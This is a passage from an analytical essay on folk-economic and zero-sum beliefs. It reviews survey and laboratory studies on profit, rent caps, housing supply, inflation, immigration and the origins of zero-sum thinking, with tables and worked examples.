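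The figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that participants "predominantly evaluated exchanges through a zero-sum lens". For one person to gain at another's expense, somebody has to lose. If participants thought that buyers lost in 30% of the ordinary exchanges and sellers in 8%, they saw a loser in at most 38% of them, and in at most 46% of the controversial ones by the same sum. In many of the exchanges they did not consider mutually beneficial, participants must have thought that somebody was just as well off as before.

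In the warehouse case, participants named the employer as the winner more often than the worker, even though the worker receives the money. The only other case in which they favoured the buyer was the sale of a kidney, where the purchase keeps the buyer alive. Mistaking money for wealth doesn't explain the warehouse result. A belief that businesses usually get the better of individuals would explain it, and would also explain why participants favoured Tony over Sally.

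### Profit and harm

Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017), in *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, found a belief of this kind in seven studies. In the first two, Americans judged real companies and industries, and they thought the ones they saw as more profitable were worse for society. Bet On It's *The Psychology of People Against Profit* gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. Across industries, the correlation between perceived profit and perceived social value was −0.67. The relationship was negative for 91% of participants when they judged industries and 66% when they judged companies.

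These people might have had a profitable and harmful industry in mind, such as tobacco. So in another study the researchers described imaginary organisations and changed only whether they were "for-profit" or "non-profit". Participants expected more harm from the for-profit ones. They also thought a company could raise its long-run profits by doing more harm.

According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the work, more profitable companies in fact tend to do more for society, for example through environmental responsibility and philanthropy. That is weak evidence that profit is good for people, since a rich company can more easily afford to give money away.

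Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people see profit as zero-sum by default. Their results also conflict with Rubin's claim that folk economics leaves out incentives. Participants readily understood that the hope of profit may lead a firm to harm others, but they were much slower to see that it may also lead the firm to make a better product. They viewed profit more favorably when the researchers prompted them to think carefully about a firm's long-run incentives, while a prompt to think about the short run did not change their view.

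The Canadians who judged the snow shovel case were fairly tolerant of profit, but they were judging what a firm is entitled to. Someone can think a firm is entitled to its usual profit and still suspect that the most profitable firms got that way by harming people.

### From one shirt to a whole economy

Short stories like these are good for finding causes because a researcher can add "because she wanted the shirt" and change nothing else, which no poll about trade with China allows. But Johnson and colleagues go further and suggest that their results help explain why many people oppose free trade and immigration.

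The story about the shirt is an odd way to study such opinions. The shirt is already in Tony's shop, so the answers don't show whether people think that higher prices lead to more shirts, and the answers are therefore no evidence for or against the wealth-allocation view. The story also leaves out everyone except Sally and Tony, so a person can believe that both sides gain from every purchase and still want to restrict imports to protect furniture workers. People who rate a third of purchases as losses for the buyer presumably still shop, so their judgments may differ from their behavior, as with the students who drew the ball's path wrongly but caught the ball.

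Judgements about shirts and opinions about the economy may not come from the same belief, because they don't seem to vary with politics in the same way. *Win–Win Denial* combines data from 1,188 participants in all the experiments. Neither their economic or social conservatism nor the number of economics courses they had taken predicted how often they thought that somebody had failed to benefit. But politics matters a great deal when people judge wider claims about who gains at whose expense.

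*The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019) reports six studies with 3,223 people in total. The first used answers from 2,128 Americans who had placed themselves on a scale from "People can only get rich at the expense of others" to the view that wealth can grow so there is enough for everyone. People on the left were closer to the zero-sum end, even after the researchers took account of income and class.

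On other subjects, the right saw a zero-sum contest. In the table, a positive correlation means that conservatives agreed with the zero-sum claim more than liberals did, and a negative correlation means the reverse.

| Claim | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|
| When someone gets richer, somebody else gets poorer | −0.27 |
| Less discrimination against minorities or women means more against whites or men | 0.61 |
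| The wealth of a few comes at the expense of many | −0.46 |
| The wealth of a few immigrants comes at the expense of many US-born citizens | 0.27 |

The last two claims are nearly the same, and the researchers put them to different people. Adding the immigrants changed which side agreed more. In another pair, some participants judged whether employees who demand higher wages gain at the expense of their employer's profits, and others judged whether employers who demand higher profits gain at the expense of wages. Conservatives were more likely to agree with the statement about employees, and liberals with the one about employers. But if a firm's revenue is fixed, a dollar gained by either side is lost by the other, so anyone reasoning from a theory about wages and profits should treat the two statements alike.

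Davidai and Ongis think people use zero-sum arguments to defend their politics. In their account, conservatives see a zero-sum conflict when someone challenges the existing order, and liberals see one when someone upholds it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people notice the losses of whichever group they sympathise with. Under either explanation, the results are hard to reconcile with Rubin's single premise, which we would expect people to apply to immigrants and billionaires alike.

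People also seem to overestimate how strongly others hold zero-sum beliefs. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025), published in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports this pattern consistently across 12 studies with 2,615 participants.

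## Whether people expect prices and rules to change behaviour

A rent cap is a better test of the wealth-allocation view than Sally's purchase of a shirt. Suppose a town has 1,000 flats that each rent for $1,000 a month, and the council caps rents at $800. Someone who assumes the number of flats is fixed will predict that tenants save $200,000 a month in total and landlords lose the same amount. If he sympathises with tenants, he has no reason to oppose the cap.

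His prediction will be about right for the first few months. But suppose that over the next ten years builders would have added 100 rented flats at a rent of $1,000 but add none at $800, and that landlords sell 100 of the existing flats to people who will live in them. The town then has 900 rented flats instead of 1,100. The remaining tenants save a total of $180,000 a month, but 200 households that would have rented in the town cannot. Counting the 100 flats that were sold, the town has 100 fewer homes than it would have had, whereas he predicted no shortfall. Landlords may also put off repairs, leaving tenants with lower rents but worse flats.

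These numbers are invented, and the loss could be much smaller, for instance if the law exempts new buildings. A person who expects a small loss may therefore be right, but on the wealth-allocation view there is no loss.

### A vote on a costly rule

*The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) used a laboratory experiment to test whether voters mistakenly judge a new policy by what it would do if everyone carried on as before. Such voters would like a policy with direct benefits, such as the rent cap, and dislike one with direct costs, even if changes in people's behaviour would outweigh those benefits or costs.

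Participants played one of two simple games, in which each player chose whether to cooperate. The second game was the first with a tax added, which cost a little for people who cooperated and more for people who did not. These payoffs illustrate how such games work, with a tax of $1 on cooperating and $4 on defecting:

| Your choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
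| No tax, you cooperate | $9 | $3 |
| No tax, you defect | $11 | $5 |
| Tax, you cooperate | $8 | $2 |
| Tax, you defect | $7 | $1 |

Without the tax, defecting earns you $2 more whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get $5 each, although they could have had $9 each by cooperating, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With the tax, cooperating earns you $1 more whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and get $8 each. The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but each player ends up $3 better off because both now cooperate.

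A voter might think that half of the other players will cooperate in either game. Without the tax, he plans to defect and expects $8 on average. With the tax, he plans to cooperate and expects $5. He votes against the tax because he accounts for its effect on his own best choice but not on everyone else's.

In an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, most participants voted against a change that lowered every payoff in a game but would have made them better off by removing a prisoner's dilemma. When a change raised every payoff but created the dilemma, they tended to support it. Asked what they expected other people to do, participants underestimated how much the change of game would alter others' choices. The economists found that this error helped cause them to vote for the worse game.

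The experiment is the most direct evidence that people underrate incentive effects, because it left out landlords, foreigners and political parties. Some participants still underrated how other people would respond, even with nobody to resent. But not everyone made this mistake, and it is milder than ignoring those responses altogether. The experiment also concerns rules more than prices, because a game between two players has no market price.

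A follow-up study, *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), suggests that policies can be designed to avoid this problem. Participants voted between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would leave them better off. When the reform was a tax of this kind, only 27.5% supported it. The economists then tried what they call priority policies, which offer incentives that appeal even to voters who expect other people to behave as before. Adding such incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7%, and 70% supported a policy that relied on the incentives alone. Most of the difference came from participants who underestimated how other people would respond. They voted for the better policy without having to understand why it was better, so support for a reform doesn't show that voters understand its indirect effects.

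### Whether more homes would lower rents

The law professor Christopher Elmendorf and the political scientists Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija surveyed urban and suburban American adults about housing three times between March 2022 and May 2023. Half of those recruited were homeowners and half were renters. The first two surveys drew on roughly 2,500 to 3,000 people, according to *When 1 + 1 = Zero* (2022), by the campaign group California YIMBY. The researchers published their results in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2025).

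The main question was about the effect of supply on price, whereas the wealth-allocation view concerns the effect of price on supply. Respondents imagined that their region's stock of homes grew a good deal more than it otherwise would, usually by 10% over five years. In some versions the cause was a law that removed local restrictions, and in others a better way of building. They then said what would happen to the prices and rents of existing homes. For comparison, the researchers asked similar questions about other goods. Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025), in *Online Appendix for “The Folk Economics of Housing”*, give these results for May 2023:

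| Change | Textbook answer | No change | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more homes: existing homes get cheaper | 35% | 16% | 49% |
| Many more homes: rents fall | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| Fewer new cars: used cars get dearer | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Free-trade agreements: goods get cheaper | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| Better fertiliser: grain gets cheaper | 58% | 16% | 26% |
| More trained plumbers: other plumbers earn less | 48% | 34% | 17% |

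About half the respondents thought that more homes would mean higher rents. Studies of real cities have found the opposite. After Auckland in New Zealand allowed denser building across much of the city, rents were 20–30% lower than in a comparison the researcher built from other places. Scholars disagree about how much of the housing problem comes from restrictions on building. In *Inequality, not regulation, drives America's housing affordability crisis*, Buchholz, Kemeny and colleagues blame inequality instead. But someone who agrees with them about the cause can still expect 10% more homes to lower rents.

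Respondents who said that home prices would rise had a slightly better case. If a new law lets the owner of a bungalow replace it with six flats, the land may become more valuable even as rents fall. This argument does not support the answers about rents.

Self-interest explains little of people's answers. Homeowners and renters made similar predictions, and more than 55% of homeowners said they wanted prices and rents in their city to be lower, though some may have said so to avoid sounding greedy.

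A better explanation is that people have seen new buildings and high rents together. New homes usually cost more than old ones, and developers like to build where they expect prices to rise. The American housing stock grew by only 0.7% a year between 2008 and 2023, so hardly anyone has seen a region's stock grow quickly. A tenant who watches a tower go up and then gets a rent increase can easily conclude that the tower caused it.

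### Supply and demand for cars but not for houses

An earlier version of the work, *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024), contrasted people's scepticism about housing with their "otherwise accurate understanding of other markets". That is generous, because nearly everyone gave the textbook answer only for used cars, whose prices had recently jumped by 45% during a widely reported shortage. About half did for trade and plumbers. Housing differed from these other markets mostly in the kind of wrong answer people gave. Those who missed the textbook answer about plumbers usually expected no change, while those who missed it about rents mostly expected the opposite of what the textbook predicts.

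The question about cars also differs from the rest in that it describes a shortage, while all the others describe something becoming more plentiful. People may find it easier to see that scarcity raises prices than that abundance lowers them. The researchers never asked what happens to used car prices when factories build more new cars, so this difference may explain part of the contrast between the answers about cars and houses.

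Other answers about housing fit this idea. The researchers asked what generally happens to rents or home prices when companies open offices in a region, rich people move into a poor neighbourhood, or affordable homes are demolished. People mostly understood these effects, according to a passage from their 2022 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Folk Economics of Housing is Folked Up* (2022). Offices and rich newcomers increase demand, and demolition reduces supply. So a person may know that demolishing homes raises the price of the remaining ones, yet not expect building homes to lower prices.

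This suggests that lay people have some notion of supply and demand. They seem to use it when a case resembles one they have seen, or when it leads to a price rise, and to forget it otherwise. The evidence also counts against Rubin's claim that folk economics treats every price as only a division of wealth, but indirectly, because respondents were not asked whether a higher price would increase the supply of homes, cars or grain.

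Housing scepticism does not seem to follow from zero-sum belief either. In the August 2022 survey, the researchers asked people to choose between pairs of statements, such as whether one person's gain usually means another's loss or usually benefits others too. Across the surveys, they also measured education, exposure to new building and several other possible causes. The correlations with scepticism were typically between 0.1 and 0.2, so any one of these factors typically accounted for at most about 4% of the variation. However, many of these people would have given a different answer a month later, and no factor can predict such unstable answers well.

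### Unstable answers and steady blame

About a third of the people in each of the first two surveys also took the next one, so Elmendorf and colleagues could compare their answers. On housing supply, people gave the same answer barely more often than if they had guessed. They were much more consistent about cars, trade, grain and wages, and more consistent still about their party and whether they had voted. Because the wording had varied between surveys, the researchers also asked some people nearly the same question twice in the last survey. Answers about housing were again less stable than answers about other markets. Elmendorf says in the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that people have "very ill-formed views" about housing supply. The researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning opinions made up on the spot.

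Unstable answers can still lean one way. Suppose that each time someone hears the question about rents, he picks an answer afresh, with a 52% chance of "rise", 27% of "fall" and 21% of "no change". He will give the same answer twice about 39% of the time:

0.52² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.39

If he chose at random among the three answers, he would do so 33% of the time, so his answers would look almost random. But among a million such people, those who expect rents to rise would outnumber those who expect them to fall by nearly two to one. The public can therefore be systematically wrong even if hardly anyone holds a settled belief.

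How strongly answers on housing favour one view is less certain than the May 2023 figures suggest. In the August 2022 survey, which used several wordings, 39% said more homes would lower home prices and 36% said they would raise them. For rents, the figures were 36% and 35%. These nearly even splits look much more like ignorance than a shared theory.

People had firmer views about whom to blame. Given a list of eleven possible culprits for high housing costs and allowed to pick three, they most often chose developers and landlords. They rarely chose homeowners, environmentalists or campaigners against development, the groups that economists and political scientists tend to name. People who blamed landlords or developers in one survey usually did so again in the next. But those who blamed landlords were only slightly more likely than others to blame developers too, which is odd if the blame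 comes from a general hostility to profit. In August 2026 Matt Grossmann, who interviewed Elmendorf for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, said the public still blamed both groups, even though housing campaigners had won state reforms and a new federal law.

Rent control fits this view of who is at fault, and more than 85% of respondents supported it in a separate survey by the same researchers. In a 2024 survey of economists, only 2% agreed that capping rents in large apartment buildings would make middle-income Americans better off, and 74% disagreed. The two results are not directly comparable, because a person can support a cap to protect sitting tenants while knowing that it will discourage building. People who object to higher prices for snow shovels may object to higher rents on the same moral grounds.

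But the answers reflect beliefs about effects as well as about fairness. Elmendorf and colleagues showed people random pairs of policies and asked which would do more to help residents of their state get housing they could afford. Respondents ranked making development cheaper and building more market-rate homes (those sold or let at the market price) among the least effective. Support for allowing more building rose by roughly 25 points when the homes were "subsidized affordable housing" instead. Boyer and Petersen would expect a difference like this, because a developer who charges the market rate looks more like a cheat than one who builds for the poor. People who care mainly about who gets to live in the new homes would also be likely to prefer subsidized housing.

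When respondents chose between invented political platforms, rent control ranked near the top of 39 policies in importance, alongside abortion and the minimum wage. Its supporters cared more about it than its opponents did, so politicians who explain the indirect effects of a rent cap stand to lose more votes than they gain.

### Interest rates and inflation

The effect of interest rates on inflation depends on how households and firms respond. When a central bank raises rates, borrowing costs more, so they borrow and spend less. Firms that sell less raise their prices more slowly, and some hire fewer people. According to textbooks, inflation therefore falls and unemployment rises.

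For *People's understanding of inflation*, Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva (2024) surveyed 2,264 Americans online between March and May 2024. Almost 57% said that inflation rises after interest rates do, and 44% said that unemployment rises. Only 13% gave the textbook answer to both, that inflation falls and unemployment rises. This is hardly better than the 11% expected from people choosing at random among "rise", "fall" and "no change". Random guessing is unlikely to lead 57% to the same wrong answer, though. The economists excluded people who wanted both to raise and to cut interest rates, so the public may be more confused than these figures suggest.

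Many respondents may have been remembering recent events instead of predicting. The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 because inflation was high, so people had seen the two together, just as they had seen new towers and high rents together. Binetti and colleagues say the question captures the link people perceive in practice, which is consistent with this reading. But some respondents also favoured cutting rates to bring inflation down, which is a mistake about cause and effect.

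*Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2022) dealt with part of this problem by giving all its respondents, 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts, the same figures for the size of each hypothetical change and for past inflation and unemployment. An earlier version of the paper describes four such changes, in interest rates, government spending, taxes and the price of oil, and reports that the experts' forecasts mostly matched standard economic models. On average, the households' forecasts differed widely from the experts', and respondents often disagreed even about whether inflation or unemployment would rise or fall.

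Part of the disagreement seems to arise because people think of different ways a change would spread through the economy. One person hears that interest rates have gone up and thinks of families putting off buying a new car. Another thinks of a firm raising its prices to cover the higher cost of its loans, and so expects inflation to rise. The second person does expect behaviour to change, but has thought of one familiar response, which most of the Canadians polled in the 1980s accepted as fair, and missed a larger one.

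Respondents in Binetti and colleagues' survey also saw few trade-offs. Between 30% and 40% thought that policymakers had to slow the economy to reduce inflation, for example by letting unemployment rise or getting households to spend less, while about 62% thought they had to reduce government debt. Many favoured freezing the prices of essentials, as Argentina did with milk. People who think inflation is unconnected to how much others spend and produce would naturally ask why a government does not just forbid price rises.

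When the economists asked people to choose the two most important causes of inflation from a list, 67% chose government spending, debt and taxes, 43% chose higher production costs, and only 15% chose the actions of businesses. In 1996, by contrast, most of the public blamed higher gasoline prices on oil companies' desire for profit, though that question offered no such list. Respondents who blamed the government for inflation often pointed to foreign aid, as people had before. Respondents overall also put unemployment at 19% on average, when it was about 4%, even though the survey had just defined the term.

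### Machines, newcomers and the number of jobs

In the same survey, 43% of respondents said that unemployment rises after technological improvements, as someone with the fixed-jobs belief would. However, 44% said the same about higher interest rates, and 40% about wage increases caused by labour laws. If a similar share of people expects unemployment to rise after almost any change, the 43% may have little to do with technology. For the same reason, the 40% figure is only weak evidence that people understand how employers respond to higher wages.

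People can also expect machines to raise unemployment without thinking the number of jobs is fixed. They may think, often correctly, that workers who lose their jobs take a year or two to find new ones. Binetti and colleagues note that technological improvement was perhaps the hardest of their changes to compare with a textbook model.

The question about plumbers is more closely related to the belief about newcomers. In May 2023, 48% of those asked thought that a large increase in the number of plumbers would lower other plumbers' wages. This is the textbook answer, and it implies that the town can employ more plumbers if each costs less. But someone who thought the number of plumbing jobs was fixed could give the same answer, because plumbers competing for those jobs would also have to accept lower pay.

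Opinions about immigrants are also hard to interpret. In a 2020 Pew Research Center poll, about three-quarters of Americans said that undocumented immigrants mostly fill jobs that citizens do not want. Many people therefore do not think that immigrants in general take their jobs. But they could give the poll answer and still believe that the number of jobs is fixed, as long as they think immigrants get the least desirable ones.

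These surveys did not include a question about how the number of jobs would change. A researcher could describe a town with 10,000 jobs, say that 1,000 immigrants find work and spend their wages there, and ask how many jobs the town has two years later. Someone who believes the number of jobs is fixed would answer 10,000. Asking the same question about 1,000 women who take up paid work, or 1,000 school-leavers, would show whether people think the number of jobs is fixed whoever the new workers are, or only when they are immigrants.

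## Who holds zero-sum beliefs, and what shaped them

Foster thought his villagers saw wealth as fixed because in their village it nearly was, while Rubin thought people everywhere inherit this view from the Stone Age. If Foster was right, people who grew up amid economic growth should be less likely to hold zero-sum beliefs. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) took up his idea in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, using an online survey of about 20,400 Americans, in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked about politics and about the incomes, jobs and home towns of each respondent's parents and grandparents. The sample resembled the adult population in age, sex and race, but 48% had a four-year degree, compared with 35% of adults.

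### Four statements and one index

Respondents said how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with four statements. In brief, they were:

- If one ethnic group in the country gets richer, this is generally at other groups' expense.
- If non-citizens in America do better economically, this is generally at citizens' expense.
- In international trade, if one country makes more money, the other generally makes less.
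- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

Only the statement about income classes had "agree" as its most common answer. For the statement about trade, it was "neither agree nor disagree". People who chose that answer may have had no opinion, as many seem to have none about housing supply, or may have thought it depends on the trade. Economists would disagree with the statement, but neutral answers are hardly evidence of a firm belief that one country's gain is another's loss.

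People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. The correlations ranged from 0.29, between the answers on citizenship and income, to 0.57, between those on ethnic groups and income. The economists then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sum of several answers that captures as much as possible of the difference between people. The result was

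score = 0.55 × ethnic + 0.40 × citizenship + 0.52 × trade + 0.52 × income

where each answer is first put on a common scale. They rescaled the score to run from 0, for someone who strongly disagrees with everything, to 1, for someone who strongly agrees with everything. The first component had an eigenvalue of 2.30, which means that it accounts for 2.30 of 4 units of variation, or 57%. If the four answers had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only 25%. A simple average of the answers gives virtually identical results.

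This gives some support to Rubin, who derived many folk-economic beliefs from one premise and would expect a person who holds one of them to hold the others. It also qualifies Davidai and Ongis's finding that the left and the right see zero-sum contests in different places. They do, but some people are also more inclined than others to see such contests everywhere. The inclination is only moderately strong. The correlation between the answers on trade and income was 0.47, so one accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other.

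The answers may agree with each other partly because of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with any statement, rather than because of economic beliefs. All four statements run in the same direction, so a respondent who agrees with everything gets a high score. In later waves, the economists also asked respondents to choose between opposite statements, such as that one country's gains generally come at the expense of others or that they generally do not. They report that their main results held, but careless answers remain a problem for some of their other findings.

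### Differences by age, race and party

The average score was 0.51, almost exactly what someone would get by choosing the middle answer every time. Individual scores varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.21, but the averages of different groups were close together. With other traits held fixed, people aged 60 or over scored 0.08 lower than people under 30, and men scored 0.03 higher than women. Black respondents scored about 0.05 higher than White respondents, and Asian Americans scored 0.02 lower than White respondents. People with household incomes above $55,000 scored about 0.03 lower than the poorest.

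Education made no consistent difference. Graduates of four-year colleges scored slightly lower than people who had stopped after high school, while people with doctorates and professional degrees scored slightly higher. The second difference was less robust. Caplan had found that education made people think more like economists. It may have that effect on questions about excessive immigration or high profits but have little effect on the belief that one group's gain is another's loss.

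Strong Republicans scored about the same as independents, and strong Democrats scored 0.06 higher. Democrats were more zero-sum about ethnic groups, income classes and trade, and Republicans were more zero-sum about non-citizens. The trade result is surprising because Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call trade an opportunity in Gallup polls from roughly the same years. A person can apparently agree that one country's earnings come out of another's and still favour trade, or reject the idea and favour tariffs. Chinoy and colleagues did not analyse any trade policies, so their results do not show whether zero-sum belief makes people protectionist.

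Age, sex, race, income, education, party, state and survey wave together account for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. So a pollster who knew all these things about two Americans would still have trouble guessing which held stronger zero-sum beliefs.

### Redistribution, discrimination and immigration

People with higher scores were more in favour of redistribution and of restricting immigration, and more likely to say that women and Black Americans face discrimination. The table compares people with the lowest possible score to people with the highest, holding income, education and party fixed. Opinions are measured from 0 to 1. The right-hand column leaves out the statement closest to each opinion, such as the one about citizenship for opinions on immigration.

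| Opinion and group | Difference, all four statements | Difference, closest statement left out |
|---|---|---|
| For redistribution, household income under $25,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| For redistribution, household income over $100,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Racism is a problem, White respondents | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Women face discrimination and should get hiring preference, women | 0.22 | – |
| The same, men | 0.36 | – |
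| Against immigration, no immigrant parents or grandparents | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Hardly anyone has the lowest or highest possible score, so these differences exaggerate the effect among most respondents. A more typical gap of one standard deviation in scores is associated with differences about a fifth as large. A one-standard-deviation change in how strongly someone leans towards the Democrats is associated with a shift in opinion two or three times as large as that, at least for redistribution and immigration.

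The right-hand column is the fairer test because it leaves out the statement that immigrants gain at citizens' expense. People who agree with that statement would naturally want fewer immigrants. The remaining link is small but real, and people who see trade and income classes as zero-sum are slightly more opposed to immigration too.

The links were strongest among people who stood to lose from the policies, so self-interest does not explain them. Rich respondents with zero-sum beliefs favoured taxes they would have to pay, and men with such beliefs favoured hiring preferences for women. This makes sense if they thought their own group had gained unfairly. Respondents' stated opinions also partly matched the petitions they signed and the organisations they gave money to.

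According to their supplement, Chinoy and colleagues measured racial attitudes with an index of two beliefs, that racism is a problem and that the legacy of slavery makes it hard for Black Americans to escape poverty. Someone could hold both and still oppose affirmative action, so they overstate their evidence when they write in the abstract that zero-sum belief is associated with support for race-based affirmative action.

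The scores were more informative about disagreements within each party. Among Democrats, opposition to immigration was 0.21 higher at the highest score than at the lowest, or 0.11 higher without the statement about citizenship. Harvard Magazine's *Democrats, Republicans, and Zero-Sum Thinking* (2025) connects this to Democrats in swing states, particularly those from industrial sectors, who worried in 2024 that immigrants strained public resources and competed for jobs. Among Republicans, support for redistribution was 0.40 higher at the highest score than at the lowest, or 0.34 higher without the statement about income classes. This is the largest link to policy, and it barely depends on the overlap between questions.

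Zero-sum Democrats were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. About 8% of the Democrats in the sample said they had, and a Democrat whose zero-sum score was 0.2 higher than another's was 3 percentage points more likely to say so. Chinoy and colleagues think such voters may have liked the way Trump set immigrants against the native-born and China against the United States.

All of these are correlations, and people's politics may partly shape their zero-sum beliefs. Someone who dislikes immigration for cultural reasons may find it convenient to believe that immigrants gain at his expense. Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026) examine whether politicians can use zero-sum framing to win support for particular policies.

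### Four generations of family history

To measure how far a family had risen, the economists asked respondents to compare their household's income with that of other families, on a scale from 1 ("far below average") to 5 ("far above average"). Respondents used the same scale to rate the households in which they, their father and their paternal grandfather grew up. The grandfather's childhood household was that of the respondent's great-grandparents, so the answers cover four generations.

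Each step a family had risen since the great-grandparents' time was associated with a zero-sum score about 0.02 lower. Someone whose family had climbed from "far below average" to "far above average" would therefore score about 0.09 lower than someone whose family had stayed at the same level. Rises in earlier generations mattered almost as much as the respondent's own.

These are vague memories. A third of respondents could not say how well off their grandfather's childhood household was. People with zero-sum beliefs might also remember their families as having fared worse than they really did. The economists therefore repeated the analysis with occupations, which are harder to misremember, and ranked them by their pay and status in 1950. People who had better jobs than their fathers again scored lower. This result is reassuring, although the check covered only about 3,400 respondents.

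It is harder to explain why only rises mattered. Among people whose families had fallen, those who had fallen a long way were no more zero-sum than those who had fallen a little. The supplement's averages also imply that respondents who reported no change were the most zero-sum, at about 0.58, compared with 0.55 for those whose families had fallen and 0.49 for those whose families had risen. Perhaps stagnation teaches people that wealth is fixed. The pattern could also come from respondents who click the same answer to every question about income, which registers as no change, and then agree with every statement, which gives them a high score.

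Immigrants scored 0.04 lower than similar people whose families had been in the country for generations, and the children of immigrants scored 0.03 lower. The grandchildren of immigrants showed no difference. Immigrants may have learned from experience that a newcomer can prosper without harming anyone. People who already believed this may also have been more willing to emigrate. Respondents also scored slightly lower if their grandparents had grown up in counties where many immigrants settled between 1860 and 1920, even when their own families had not immigrated, though this link was weaker.

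Slavery took wealth from one group and gave it to another, so Chinoy and colleagues expected descendants of enslaved people to be more zero-sum. Black respondents who said they had enslaved ancestors scored 0.02 higher on zero-sum thinking than those who did not, though 44% of Black respondents did not know. The difference was seven times as large among White respondents, 6% of whom reported an enslaved ancestor of some kind, such as an indentured servant or a concentration camp prisoner. The economists suggest that racism affected all Black Americans, whether or not their ancestors were enslaved, which would make the difference among them smaller.

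Careless answers are a more likely explanation for much of the difference among White respondents. In the later waves, nearly 5% of all respondents said that the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War applied to their ancestors, which cannot be right because only about 6% of the sample was Asian American of any origin. The economists also reran their analysis on the most attentive half of the sample, leaving out people who chose extreme or middle answers unusually often, admitted to not paying full attention, or missed an instruction hidden in a question.

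| Difference in score | All respondents | Most attentive half |
|---|---|---|
| Each step up since great-grandparents | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Respondent is an immigrant | −0.041 | −0.039 |
| Black rather than White | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| Enslaved ancestor, Black respondents | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Enslaved ancestor, White respondents | 0.144 | 0.029 |
| Grew up in a county where half the people were slaves in 1860, rather than none | 0.017 | 0.018 |

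Removing inattentive respondents shrank the link between zero-sum beliefs and White respondents' enslaved ancestors by four-fifths, and the link with family income by two-fifths. The difference among Black respondents was no longer statistically significant, though it had not shrunk much and only about 1,000 of them were left. We would expect links to shrink if some of the people removed had said yes to everything, including questions about their ancestors, whereas removing random clicks should have made real links look stronger. The test is strict, as the economists point out, and even careful respondents often miss the hidden instruction. But it makes the results on immigration, race and county much more trustworthy than those on enslaved ancestors.

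The result for counties is the best evidence that slavery matters, since respondents had to remember only where they grew up, and the data on slavery came from the 1860 census. It held for White and Black respondents combined, after controlling for race. The difference is small, however, and counties that relied on slavery still differ from others in many ways, including poverty.

### Growth in the first twenty years

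Younger Americans hold stronger zero-sum beliefs than older ones. People born in the early 1980s scored 0.13 higher on zero-sum beliefs than people born in the early 1940s. Younger Americans also grew up in a slower-growing economy. In the decades before 1970, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans grew 12% to 88% per decade. Since then, they have changed by between −5% and 14% per decade.

The pattern fits Foster's theory well, although people born in the 1990s scored slightly lower than those born in the early 1980s. It also fits the theory that people become less zero-sum as they age. In a three-year survey, everyone born in 1950 is about 70, so there is no way to tell the effect of a 1950s childhood from the effect of being 70.

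Other countries boomed at different times, so the two can be separated. The World Values Survey has asked roughly 192,000 people in 72 countries to rate on a ten-point scale whether people can get rich only at others' expense, the same question Davidai and Ongis used. Chinoy and colleagues matched 91,029 of these people to the growth of their country's income per head during their first twenty years. They then compared people within each country, adjusting for age and for anything that affected everyone born in the same year worldwide.

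People who grew up during faster economic growth were less zero-sum. This is the most convincing of the findings about origins, because it doesn't rely on respondents' memories and their beliefs couldn't have caused the growth rate during their childhood. But the effect is tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, each additional percentage point of yearly growth lowers zero-sum belief by 0.0037. Over twenty years, growth of 1% a year raises incomes by 22%, while growth of 5% multiplies them by more than two and a half. Yet by this estimate, someone who grew up with 5% growth would be only about 0.015 less zero-sum than someone who grew up with 1%, or a little over a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale.

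A country's growth can also come with other changes, such as better schools or the end of a war, and these may be what affects people's beliefs.

In the same data, people with more zero-sum beliefs were again more likely to support redistribution, oppose immigration and be on the left. The link with being on the left was also weak, as people who gave the most zero-sum answers placed themselves only about half a point further left, on a 1-to-10 scale, than those who gave the least. The international question may not measure the same thing as the American index. When the economists put it to 8,801 of their own respondents, its correlation with the index was only 0.18, so each accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other.

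### Envy and effort in Kananga

Nathan Nunn, one of the four economists behind the American survey, also worked on a study in Kananga, a place much more like Foster's village. Kananga is a city of about 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with few paved roads and no reliable electricity. *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development* (Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) examines why beliefs that discourage people from getting ahead, such as the fear that success attracts witchcraft, are so common when they seem to make people poorer.

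They answer that such beliefs can leave people better off in a zero-sum economy. Suppose two traders compete for customers who spend a total of $100 a day, and each trader's share depends on how long his stall is open. The traders count the effort of each hour's work as a $2 cost.

| Hours open | First trader's gain | Second trader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both 8 | $34 | $34 |
| First 12, second 8 | $36 | $24 |
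| Both 12 | $26 | $26 |

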